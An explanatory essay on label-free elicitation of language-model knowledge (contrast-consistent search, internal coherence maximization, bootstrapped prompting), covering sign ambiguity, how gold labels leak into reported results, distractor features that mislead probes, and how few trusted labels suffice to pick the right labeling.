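# Small trusted label sets as anchors and checks for label-free elicitation

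## What is label-free elicitation, and where do labels still enter it?

Label-free elicitation, or unsupervised elicitation, is a way to draw out what a language model has learned. It trains or searches on the model's own answers, without information about which are right. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict very large amounts of text, then fit it to a task with labels, which are marks that people attach to examples, such as "true" beside a claim or "better" beside one of two replies. Label-free methods instead look for a set of answers that agree with one another. They assume that pretraining has already taught the model something about what makes a sum correct or a reply helpful, so the methods only need to elicit it.

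Human labels become less reliable as tasks get harder. Anyone with patience can mark a school arithmetic problem, but someone checking a long program for a subtle fault, or judging a claim at the edge of some science, may get it wrong, and training then passes the mistake on to the model. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this happens. A model trained to imitate human text can pick up common misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings can learn to produce errors that the raters miss. Making the model bigger fixes neither problem, because both come from the training objective, not from a lack of ability.

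*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) measures one such gap. Five annotators were shown pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which post the man had written. They were right on 60% of the test pairs and only 53.8% of the pairs meant for teaching the model. A pretrained model given correct labels for its examples reached about 80%, so it had an ability that the annotators' labels could not have brought out. Wen and colleagues could tell this only because the bloggers had stated their own gender.

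Gold labels are labels we take to be correct because of how they were obtained, for example by proof, measurement or careful expert review. A trusted set is a small collection of examples with gold labels. Whether a label counts as gold is partly a matter of degree. Wen and colleagues got the labels for one benchmark by having another AI model check each step of a solution against a reference solution, and for another by taking the majority vote of four people.

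### Reading answers from a model's activations

Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works on a model's activations and ignores what the model writes. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers compute while processing a text.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts with yes-no questions, each completed both ways. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These statements form a contrast pair, in which one is true and the other false, and nobody has to label which is which. The researcher runs both through the model and records the activations at the last word of each. The activations differ because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because only one is true. To remove the first difference, CCS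 subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" activations. The remaining difference within each pair should then mostly reflect truth.

Next comes a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. In CCS it is a weighted sum of the activation numbers, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 and read as the probability that the statement is true. Write p⁺ for the probability that the probe gives to the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the one it gives to the "No" statement. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible:

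(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. This term alone allows a useless solution, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything is perfectly consistent. The second term measures confidence and is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Alone, it allows a probe that assigns both statements a probability of 0. The combined loss penalizes both solutions, as it is 0.25 for the pair (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (0, 0), but only 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1). After training, the answer to a question depends on whether the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above or below one half.

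But (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01. The loss pushes the two cat statements to opposite ends of the scale, but it is the same whichever end represents truth. Fry and colleagues show that each answer depends on whether a weighted difference between the two activations is positive, so reversing the sign of the weights reverses every answer in the dataset. Because of this sign ambiguity, a probe can separate two groups without showing which group is the true one. Reversing the sign of a probe that is right 90% of the time makes it right 10% of the time, with the same loss.

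Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets of questions about sentiment, topic, inference and common sense. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction that made the two possible answers come out equally often. An ordinary probe, trained on labels, reached 83.7%. The models "know" the answers in the fairly modest sense that a simple classifier like this probe could read them from the activations, given labels to train on.

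A second version of the method drops the loss. It subtracts one normalized activation in each pair from the other, finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component), and sorts the questions by which side of zero they fall on. The reasoning is that the two halves of a pair are nearly the same text, so the largest remaining difference should be truth. This version averaged 70.1% in the same experiments. On five datasets, Fry and colleagues found that it scored slightly higher than CCS, at 73.1% against 71.1%, and concluded that the pairing of the data matters more than the particular loss. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so this version has the same ambiguity as CCS. Neither version requires the feature it finds to be truth, so both can find another strong feature instead.

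### Searching for labels that support one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, goes back to what the model outputs. Each example is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a math problem, and the model gives a probability to the words "True" and "False" after it. A candidate labeling is one complete assignment of true or false to all the examples. ICM gives every candidate labeling a score:

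U = α × mutual predictability − inconsistencies

To compute mutual predictability, the method hides one example's label, shows the model all the other examples with their labels, and records the log probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. The sum is high when the labels express a single concept that the model can infer from the other examples. It can also be high when every label is "True", so the score has a second term that counts pairs of logically inconsistent labels. A pair is inconsistent if it marks two different answers to one problem as true, or if it says both that reply A is better than reply B and that B is better than A. α sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

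Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. The logical rule requires opposite labels within each pair, which leaves four candidate labelings. If the claim favoring honesty is true, the model can easily predict that the claim favoring correct code is also true, so the labeling that approves of both scores well. The opposite labeling, which approves of lying and cheating, also satisfies the rule and scores lower only because the model assigns "True" a lower probability after praise of lying. ICM therefore has some basis, which CCS lacks, for choosing between a labeling and its opposite. That basis comes from the ordinary meaning of "True" in pretraining text.

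With a thousand examples there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings, far too many to score, so ICM searches:

1. Pick eight examples and label them at random.
2. Draw another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds more probable in view of the current ones.
3. If the new label breaks a rule, try the permitted combinations for the two examples in conflict and keep the one with the best score.
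4. Compute U again. If it has risen, keep the change. If it has fallen, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Starting the search with eight labeled examples is a compromise between labeling none and giving every example a random label. With none, the model performs near chance because it has no examples to infer the task from, while random labels on everything often leave the search stuck. The search can revisit the eight starting labels, which limits the harm from wrong ones. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, with a small model, starting with eight wrong labels lowered accuracy moderately but did not make the run fail.

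When the search finishes, its labels replace human labels as the model's training data. Wen and colleagues report three main tests in the second version of their paper. In GSM8K, the task is to label whether a solution to a school math problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it is to label whether an answer to a question that invites a common misconception is true. In Alpaca, it is to label which of two replies is more helpful and harmless.

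| Benchmark | Asking the model directly (approx.) | CCS | ICM | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (gold) |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (gold) |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) |

In the Alpaca row, the labels in the last column came from one annotator per example, while the test labels came from a vote of four, so ICM beat labels from single crowdworkers, not gold labels. On the blog posts, ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for gold labels. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it performed as well as a counterpart trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

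In one control, they randomly corrupted correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on the corrupted labels did worse than models trained on ICM's. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern. On a benchmark of opinions from different countries, ICM labels gave 71.7% and gold labels gave 71.2%, while labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did worse. So checking the accuracy of a set of labels does not check the accuracy of a model trained on them, or vice versa.

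*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) examined ICM's components to find out how much of its performance is due to its elaborate score. The main alternative it tested was bootstrapped few-shot prompting. A few-shot prompt puts some labeled examples before the question. In the bootstrapped version, the model first labels a random batch of examples with no help. Eight of these predictions, half "True" and half "False", then go in front of the next batch as if they were correct. The new predictions become the examples in a longer prompt, which holds 32 or 128 of them. This method has no overall score to maximize, and it is faster. ICM took hours to label 256 examples with a large model on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

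Shrivastava and colleagues measured how much of the gap between direct prompting and gold labels a method closed. If a model scores 50% when asked directly and 70% with gold labels, a method that brings it to 68% has closed 90% of the gap. Bootstrapping, with the logical rules enforced after each round, closed 83–100% of the gap when the labels were used in prompts and 91–99% when they were used in training. Surprisingly, prompts with random labels closed 53–93%. The examples apparently help by showing the model what kind of task it is doing, whatever their labels. Self-labeling also worked in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), where a model that screens for dangerous actions labeled its own training data after some reasoning, then learned to give those labels without reasoning first. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained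 on the true labels.

Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing the gap on GSM8K or Alpaca is not much of an achievement, since these simple tricks nearly do it. The gap also depends on the number of gold labels. When they raised the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, training on gold labels improved by about ten percentage points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to near chance.

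### Where the labels come back in

As described, none of these methods uses labels to find answers. Their published scores, however, depend on labels for more than measuring accuracy.

CCS yields a probe and its mirror image, and someone has to choose between them. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy of both on the test set and reported the higher figure. This takes only one yes-or-no answer from the labels for each test set, but it can raise the reported accuracy a lot, because no probe can then score below 50%. Fry and colleagues oriented their probes by the same rule and included some with random weights for comparison. Without that rule, the random probes should average about 50%, since a random direction and its opposite are equally likely. With it, they averaged 63.9%, and 72.9% on one of the models. It seems that using test labels to choose the sign of a random direction already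 covers about two thirds of the distance from chance to CCS's accuracy.

In principle, a user can settle the sign, meaning which group holds the true statements, without labels. Burns and colleagues point out that if two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false. The group containing the joined statement is therefore the false one. This depends on the model representing such combinations properly, and they used the simpler rule in their own evaluations. A user with a few gold labels hardly needs this method, since very few labels are enough to tell a good probe from its reverse.

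Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, orient their unsupervised probes by AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reversing a probe turns an AUROC of 0.25 into 0.75, so picking the better direction again removes every result below 0.5. Their paper aims to show label-free methods failing under harder conditions, and failures are more convincing when the methods had this help from labels, but successes should be given less weight. On a balanced set of safe and malicious computer command sequences, they found that CCS could reach an AUROC of 0.75 with a small model. A security team with no labels could have trained the same probe, got the sign wrong, and spent its time investigating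 the safe sequences.

A probe also has to read from a particular layer of the model, and Wen and colleagues found that the accuracy of CCS varies strongly from layer to layer. Canavan and colleagues used the layer on which CCS did best on the unmodified GSM8K problems, for which they had labels. Choosing a layer this way can pass on more information from the labels than choosing the sign does, up to five bits for their smaller model, which has 32 layers. The advantage is less direct on their other datasets, because the layer chosen on GSM8K may not suit them. Burns and colleagues mostly avoided using labels to choose a layer. They read from the last layer by default, and where a model had two halves to choose from, they took the half with the lower unsupervised loss, which needs no labels. But in an experiment on how few contrast pairs CCS needs, they trained with the question wording that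 had given the best accuracy when they asked the model directly, and identifying that wording requires labels.

The CCS results in the table above relied even more on labels. For each benchmark, Wen and colleagues reported the best CCS accuracy over all layers and both directions. This selection favors CCS, the baseline, so the table if anything understates ICM's lead over it.

Some methods have a hyperparameter that can only be tuned for accuracy with labels. Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with one that trades off how far apart the two halves of each pair lie along a direction against how far their midpoint is from zero. A number λ sets the balance. Accuracy averaged 71.8% when λ was tuned to make the probe resemble the one CCS finds, and 75.6% when λ was tuned for accuracy by a search that used labels. The loss itself uses no labels in either case, so the gain of nearly four points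 comes from the tuning. Fry and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a small number of labeled examples, in effect a trusted set, might be enough to set λ, but they did not test it.

Labels can also enter before the method starts, through the choice of data. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both answers were equally common. Canavan and colleagues filtered GSM8K to leave one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, then varied the mix in some of their experiments. Both steps require labels and reveal the base rate, the share of examples that are true. Bootstrapping uses the base rate directly when it fills its prompts with equal numbers of "True" and "False". In a real search for malicious code, nearly everything is harmless, and nobody can balance the data without first knowing which items are malicious.

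ICM is cleaner than the probes in several of these respects. Its eight starting labels are random. Wen and colleagues always started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many changes. They based this decision on the speed of the search on the training examples and used no validation data. They thought their first results were too good to be true, so they reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and a coauthor replicated the findings with separate code. These checks were careful, but later attempts to reproduce ICM with the published code have had problems.

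Even so, labels seem to have entered the method in one place. Wen and colleagues describe the rule for TruthfulQA as saying that two different answers cannot both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule actually used required answers to the same question to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if their gold labels differed. If a question has six proposed answers, there are 64 ways to label them, and this rule allows only two. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host a national government, and the proposed answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg share a gold label. The rule requires all four to be labeled true or all four to be labeled false, so a model that is sure about Rome can infer the other three labels. Deleting the labels from the file might not have exposed the problem, because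 the datasets contain separate identifiers that mark which combinations of labels are allowed.

When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rule, results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, so most of the rise from 60% to 90.9% probably has another source. But the main result is that ICM comes within 1.1 points of gold labels, and moderate help from the rule is enough to account for so small a gap. The GSM8K figure is better evidence because the rule there compares the final numbers in two solutions, which anyone can read without knowing which solution is right.

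One could object that this standard is too strict, because any method that relies on a pretrained model already depends on human guidance. Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes this argument about computer vision, where researchers call systems "unsupervised" even though they depend on what people chose to photograph, collect and filter. Lao would keep the word but asks authors to state which parts of a pipeline are label-free. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, similarly argue that for language models the search for coherence is unsupervised, but the signal it uses comes from pretraining, and the whole pipeline is semi-supervised. Their main theorem gives a worst-case lower bound on accuracy for a learner that has some labeled examples and uses coherence as a check on overfitting them. The best available theory thus treats coherence as a supplement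 to a few labels, and the paper only conjectures that coherence can be enough without any labels under suitable conditions.

Users can still draw on a pretrained model's knowledge when they apply the method to a problem that nobody can mark, but they no longer have an answer key. Wen and colleagues had between 933 and 2,971 test labels for each of their three main benchmarks, while someone facing a question beyond ordinary human judgment may have a few dozen expensive ones. Users need this small trusted set for three jobs that the answer key does, largely unnoticed, in published work. The first is choosing between a probe and its mirror image, between layers or settings, or between whole candidate labelings. The second is detecting failure, since Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method can show no sign of trouble until it has already caused harm. The third is measuring accuracy,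 which takes more labels, because a set that easily distinguishes 90% from 10% may be far too small to distinguish 77% from 67%.

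## Why can several different labelings all look consistent?

A consistency test checks how answers fit together, and many different sets of answers can fit together equally well. The simplest example is a probe and its mirror image, which gives the opposite answer to every question. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that for any way of sorting the questions into two groups, there is a probe that produces exactly that sorting and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

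### A meaningless labeling with a perfect score

The construction takes a few lines of algebra:

1. Choose any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0. It can be the correct answer, the length of the question or the toss of a coin.
2. Where the rule gives 1, let the probe output p⁺ = 1 for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ = 0 for the "No" statement.
3. Where the rule gives 0, let it output p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1.
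4. Put these numbers into the CCS loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)². The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the first term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the second term is zero as well.
5. Read off the answers. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is 1 wherever the rule gave 1 and 0 wherever it gave 0, so the probe's answers match the rule exactly.

Take four questions and a silly rule: answer "Yes" if the thing the question is about starts with a letter from A to M.

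| Question | Correct answer | (p⁺, p⁻) for the truth | Answer by alphabet | (p⁺, p⁻) for the alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | (1, 0) | Yes | (1, 0) |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | (0, 1) | Yes | (1, 0) |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | (1, 0) | No | (0, 1) |
| Is seven an even number? | No | (0, 1) | No | (0, 1) |

Every pair in the table has a loss of zero, so the two probes tie. The alphabet probe and its mirror image each get two of the four questions right, so choosing the sign correctly does not help. Four questions allow sixteen labelings, and each labeling has a probe with zero loss.

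A second theorem covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 and are rarely perfectly consistent. If you replace both of a trained probe's probabilities by 1 minus themselves wherever its answer differs from the labeling you want, the loss stays the same. For example, a probe might give 0.8 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.3 to "Are cats mammals? No". It answers yes, because the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 is above one half. After the replacement, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.7, and the answer is no. Both before and after, the sum misses 1 by 0.1 and the most confident probability is 0.2 away from certainty, so the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. (Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence term that counts closeness to 1 as well as to 0. The original term pulls probabilities downward for no good reason.) Every false labeling can therefore reach the same loss as the true one.

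The theorems only show that such probes exist. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which may be unable to express some of them, and training may never find others. But requiring the probe to be linear rules out few labelings of the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, so a linear probe has 4,096 weights, while two thousand contrast pairs give it about 4,000 outputs to match. Unless the activations are redundant, some set of weights reproduces any labeling of those questions that uses both answers. Testing on new questions rules out more labelings, because a probe fitted to random labels has learned no rule that applies to them. However, a probe that tracks a real property of the text can still label new questions consistently, even if that property isn't truth.

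### Probes find what stands out

The labeling a method finds therefore depends on which features of the text the model represents most strongly. These salient features may have nothing to do with truth. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding one to prompts about film reviews. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, whether each review was positive or negative, and put the word "Banana" at the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" at the end of the rest. The label-free methods recovered the sentiment well without the extra words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% when the words were added. A standard clustering algorithm and the method based on principal components sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and many of the fifty CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy.

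CCS can do this with a probe that combines two properties, the label and the final word. The probe's output is high for "positive" followed by "Banana" and for "negative" followed by "Shed", and low for the other two combinations, so its loss is low. A plain "Banana" detector would have a high loss, because both statements in a contrast pair end in the same word and would get the same probability. The combination is the construction above with "Banana" as the rule, and Chinchilla evidently represents it clearly enough for a linear probe to read.

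Inserting "Banana" into a dataset is unrealistic, so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt introduced a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and mostly ignored the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only check whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the answer, since that would produce the same behavior. Under either explanation, the probes mostly fail to track the sentiment of the reviews.

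In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt explained this but did not state Alice's answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong topic for companies while doing well on the other thirteen topics, so a check on those topics alone would have missed the error. The other methods mostly got the companies right.

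The distractions did not always mislead the methods. On the same topic dataset, the random words were less prominent than the topic, and the methods still did fairly well. A model with additional training in following instructions was also less affected, and the experimenters had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar effect. Which features are most prominent varies with the model and the data, so a method's success on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another.

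*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on Llama 2 7B with one of the two loss terms removed. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 81%, and the consistency term alone gave 60%. The confidence term therefore does more than rule out useless answers. It rewards outputs near the extremes, which the probe can produce without larger weights by choosing a direction along which the activations vary a lot. The term thus favors high-variance directions, which often include truth in a well-made set of contrast pairs. Where CCS performed unreliably, they found that the pairs had failed to isolate a single feature.

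### Professors, politics and poems

Canavan and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a wider range of methods and with more realistic distractions, using the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Their methods included direct questions, bootstrapped prompts, CCS, principal-component probes and ensembles, which add up the scores of many probes. They also tried easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy examples with reliable labels in the hope that the behavior carries over to hard ones. The easy examples were simple comparisons of numbers.

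The first dataset pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K math problem, and the task is to judge which is better. Each experiment added one feature that favored or marked a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the feature carried no information about which was correct.

| Added feature | What changed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | A line says that a professor gave the answer one solution reaches | Most methods fell by more than 10 points |
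| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and periods | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |

A ten-point fall in accuracy can reflect a larger change in behavior, because a method that always agrees with a randomly assigned professor is still right half the time. If a method that scores 75% starts following the professor on 40% of the problems, its accuracy falls only to 65%.

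Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three. This is plausible but somewhat circular, since the damage is also their evidence for the salience. The LIAR dataset provides better evidence that salience matters. It collects political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with one label for factual correctness and another for political stance. The two sets of labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the stance labels better, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal-component probes still matched the stance labels better. This may be partly because an 8B model does not know whether many of these statements are true, but a good method would then return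 uncertain answers instead of political ones.

The third dataset, Civil Comments, consists of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The ensembles that had passed on LIAR failed here, and bootstrapping had failed on LIAR, so no method passed both tests. Canavan and colleagues tried a published remedy, which sorts activations into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately to remove distracting features. It did not noticeably help CCS or the principal-component probe ignore the professor.

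These tests did not include ICM. Wen and colleagues cite the problem that Farquhar and colleagues raised and argue that mutual predictability addresses it. Mutual predictability helps with the arbitrary labelings in the theorem, because labels from coin tosses do not predict one another. But it does not rule out the political labeling of LIAR, since a model that has read a few dozen statements sorted by party can easily guess the next label. It narrows the candidates from all possible labelings to those that express a concept the model recognizes, and a dataset can contain several of these. The failure of bootstrapping on LIAR supports this, because bootstrapping also relies on the model inferring labels from its earlier ones.

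In the LIAR test, the methods favored a concept that the user did not want, but a method can also fail because the concept the user wants is not salient enough. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined a user who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentions the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM, running on a 70B Llama model, did no better than guessing. The sun labeling breaks no logical rule, and a model could easily infer the pattern from examples. But nothing in the task directs the search toward it, and the model's judgment of poems has little to do with the sun.

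### Is the truth one item on a short list?

Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, expected this kind of ambiguity and argued in late 2022 that it might be manageable. The argument concerns future models that know more than people do, and Burns offered its premises as hypotheses:

1. A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features, meaning features that obey the same consistency rules as truth. It may represent what is actually the case and what a human would say, but probably not what Bill Gates would say, unless a prompt brings Gates up.
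2. Researchers can list these features. They might find one with a method like CCS, then search for another low-loss feature that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until none are left.
3. One of the features on the list is what the model itself takes to be true.

If all three hold, very little information is missing. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so three bits can pick one item out of eight. Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would be missing at this stage, and thought that even ten, enough to pick one of 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. The number of gold labels needed to supply those bits is a separate calculation.

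The theorem alone does not refute the first premise, because it concerns the labelings that some probe could produce, whereas Burns was counting the features that a model really represents. Farquhar and colleagues reject the premise because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people can help a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. They also cite work by Fabien Roger, who built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Burns's exception for prompts is also large, because the texts in a dataset act as prompts, as when the statements in LIAR led Llama to represent political features without any instruction to do so.

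Critics also pointed out that there could be far more candidates. Suppose a model stores each of a hundred unrelated facts along its own direction, with true at one end and false at the other. A probe that adds up the hundred directions reads off the truth, but a probe that reverses some of them first is equally consistent. Each direction can be reversed or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ truth-like directions, and choosing one takes a hundred bits instead of three. With four facts, the same construction gives the sixteen labelings of the toy example. Real models probably do not keep facts so separate, but they may well store facts in groups, such as the claims that one political party accepts, and the same arithmetic then applies to the groups. Defenders reply that a model with a limited number of parameters cannot compute exponentially many features. The two sides can both be right, because the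 defenders are counting the features a model computes and the critics are counting the directions a probe could find. CCS searches over directions, so the critics' count applies to it, unless only a few of those directions are salient enough to be plausible candidates.

When Farquhar and colleagues added random words to the topic dataset, CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes found the words. This looks more like a choice between two strong candidates than a draw from 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings. I would not put much weight on the range of one to three bits, though, because nobody seems to have counted the strong candidates in a realistic dataset.

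The second premise has gained some practical support since 2022. Schouten and Bloem rewrote the aim of CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra calculation that returns a set of directions at once, each scored by how well it separates the contrast pairs. Their method doesn't depend on random starting weights, and it can recover more than one feature from the same data. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 principal components or random probes into ensembles, in the similar hope that at least one candidate would be right. The ensembles did better than single probes in some tests, but not reliably.

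A search for uncorrelated features could also miss the most important distinction, the one between the truth and informed human opinion. If informed human opinion is right on 90% of a balanced set of questions, its correlation with the truth is 0.8. A search that had already found human opinion and required zero correlation would reject the truth. To include it, the search would have to accept candidates that agree on most questions, which would make the list longer. The list can also depend on which layer is searched. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes with gold labels at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, simple facts about cities became readable in early to middle layers, but arithmetic only much later, so a list made at one layer could leave out what is readable at another.

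Their results also bear on the third premise. A probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. It was tracking a mixture of truth and the presence of "not". By the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of statement, which supports the idea of a general truth feature. But truth became hard to read when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction that the probes found. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, across 16 models, the direction for "is true" was not the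 exact opposite of the direction for "is false", whereas CCS assumes a single axis with truth at one end and falsehood at the other.

A feature that predicts correct answers may not be the model's own belief. It could instead represent what a well-informed person would believe, and the two would give the same answers on any question that such a person gets right. A model trained only to predict text may not even have beliefs of its own, apart from those of the writers it imitates. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants correct answers, as long as the two agree. The sun poems show a more practical way for the premise to fail, which is that no number of bits will select the wanted concept if it is not on the list.

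Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has worked on eliciting what models know, mostly agreed with Burns but thought the debate over labels missed the main question. Christiano argued that label-free methods work when a model represents truth simply enough, and that methods trained on labels need roughly the same condition to generalize. If truth is a single direction, then "answers that look true to people" should be more complicated to compute, and stricter consistency checks could rule it out. Christiano thought a simple enough representation was more likely than not, at least for some time after models pass human level, and would also use any available labels.

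I think simplicity is necessary here but not sufficient, because a label-free method can pick another simple feature that varies more. "Ends in Banana" and "the professor agrees" are both about as simple as a feature can be. On the topic dataset with an older model, T5-11B, the label-free probes performed at chance while a linear probe with labels solved the task. Farquhar and colleagues take this to mean that the information was there in linear form but was not salient enough. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they scored the labeled probe on its own training data, where a linear probe with thousands of weights can do well by memorizing. The near-perfect scores that Poulis and colleagues report for simple facts are better evidence because they come from held-out statements.

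*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses simplicity to explain when training favors the truth. Suppose a training corpus answers every problem in two ways, once correctly and once wrongly. If the wrong answers are random, a learner that tries to compress the data has to memorize each one, while a single rule gives all the correct answers, so the truth compresses better. If the wrong answers follow a false rule that is just as simple, compression does not favor the truth. The experiments did not confirm a finer prediction of this theory, that models reject false rules more strongly when those rules require more constants. The theory is therefore a reason for caution about coherent errors, but it does not yet provide a way to measure how much simpler the truth must be than its rivals.

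Burns planned to get the last few bits without labels. One proposal was to test the candidates on questions that no human can answer. A feature for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50% on these, while a feature for the model's own belief should be confident. People are often confident when they are wrong, but researchers can avoid this problem by choosing questions on which nobody has an opinion. Simulated characters who are not human are harder to rule out. A model could represent the views of an imaginary expert who knows as much as it does but is mistaken about one subject, and that feature would be confident too. With gold labels, researchers don't have to guess how each candidate would behave, because they can compare its answers with the right ones. But this exposes the imaginary expert only if the trusted set includes questions on the subject the expert is wrong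 about.

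## How few labels are enough to choose the right labeling?

One gold label is usually enough to tell a nearly perfect probe from the same probe with its labels flipped, but choosing the better of two mediocre candidates whose accuracies differ by three points can take hundreds. The number depends on how many candidates there are, how often they disagree and how good the best one is. This section starts with the easiest case and drops one simplifying assumption at a time. Unless stated otherwise, the gold labels are correct, and the user draws the trusted examples at random from the examples that need labels.

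### Which end of the probe is true?

Suppose a probe sorts questions into two groups, and reading it in one direction gives the right answer to 70% of them. The opposite direction is then right on 30%. The user labels a few random questions and picks the direction that matches more of the labels.

With one label, the user picks the wrong direction if that question is among the 30%. With three labels, the user does so if two or three of the questions are among the 30%, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The same calculation gives the following risks for larger odd numbers of labels.

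| Accuracy of the better direction | 1 label | 5 labels | 11 labels | 21 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| 70% | 30% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |

For the 70% probe, 15 labels bring the risk of choosing the wrong direction down to 5%. A weaker probe needs more labels, but a mistake also does less harm because its two directions are closer in accuracy. At exactly 50%, the two directions are equally accurate, so the choice makes no difference and no number of labels can settle it.

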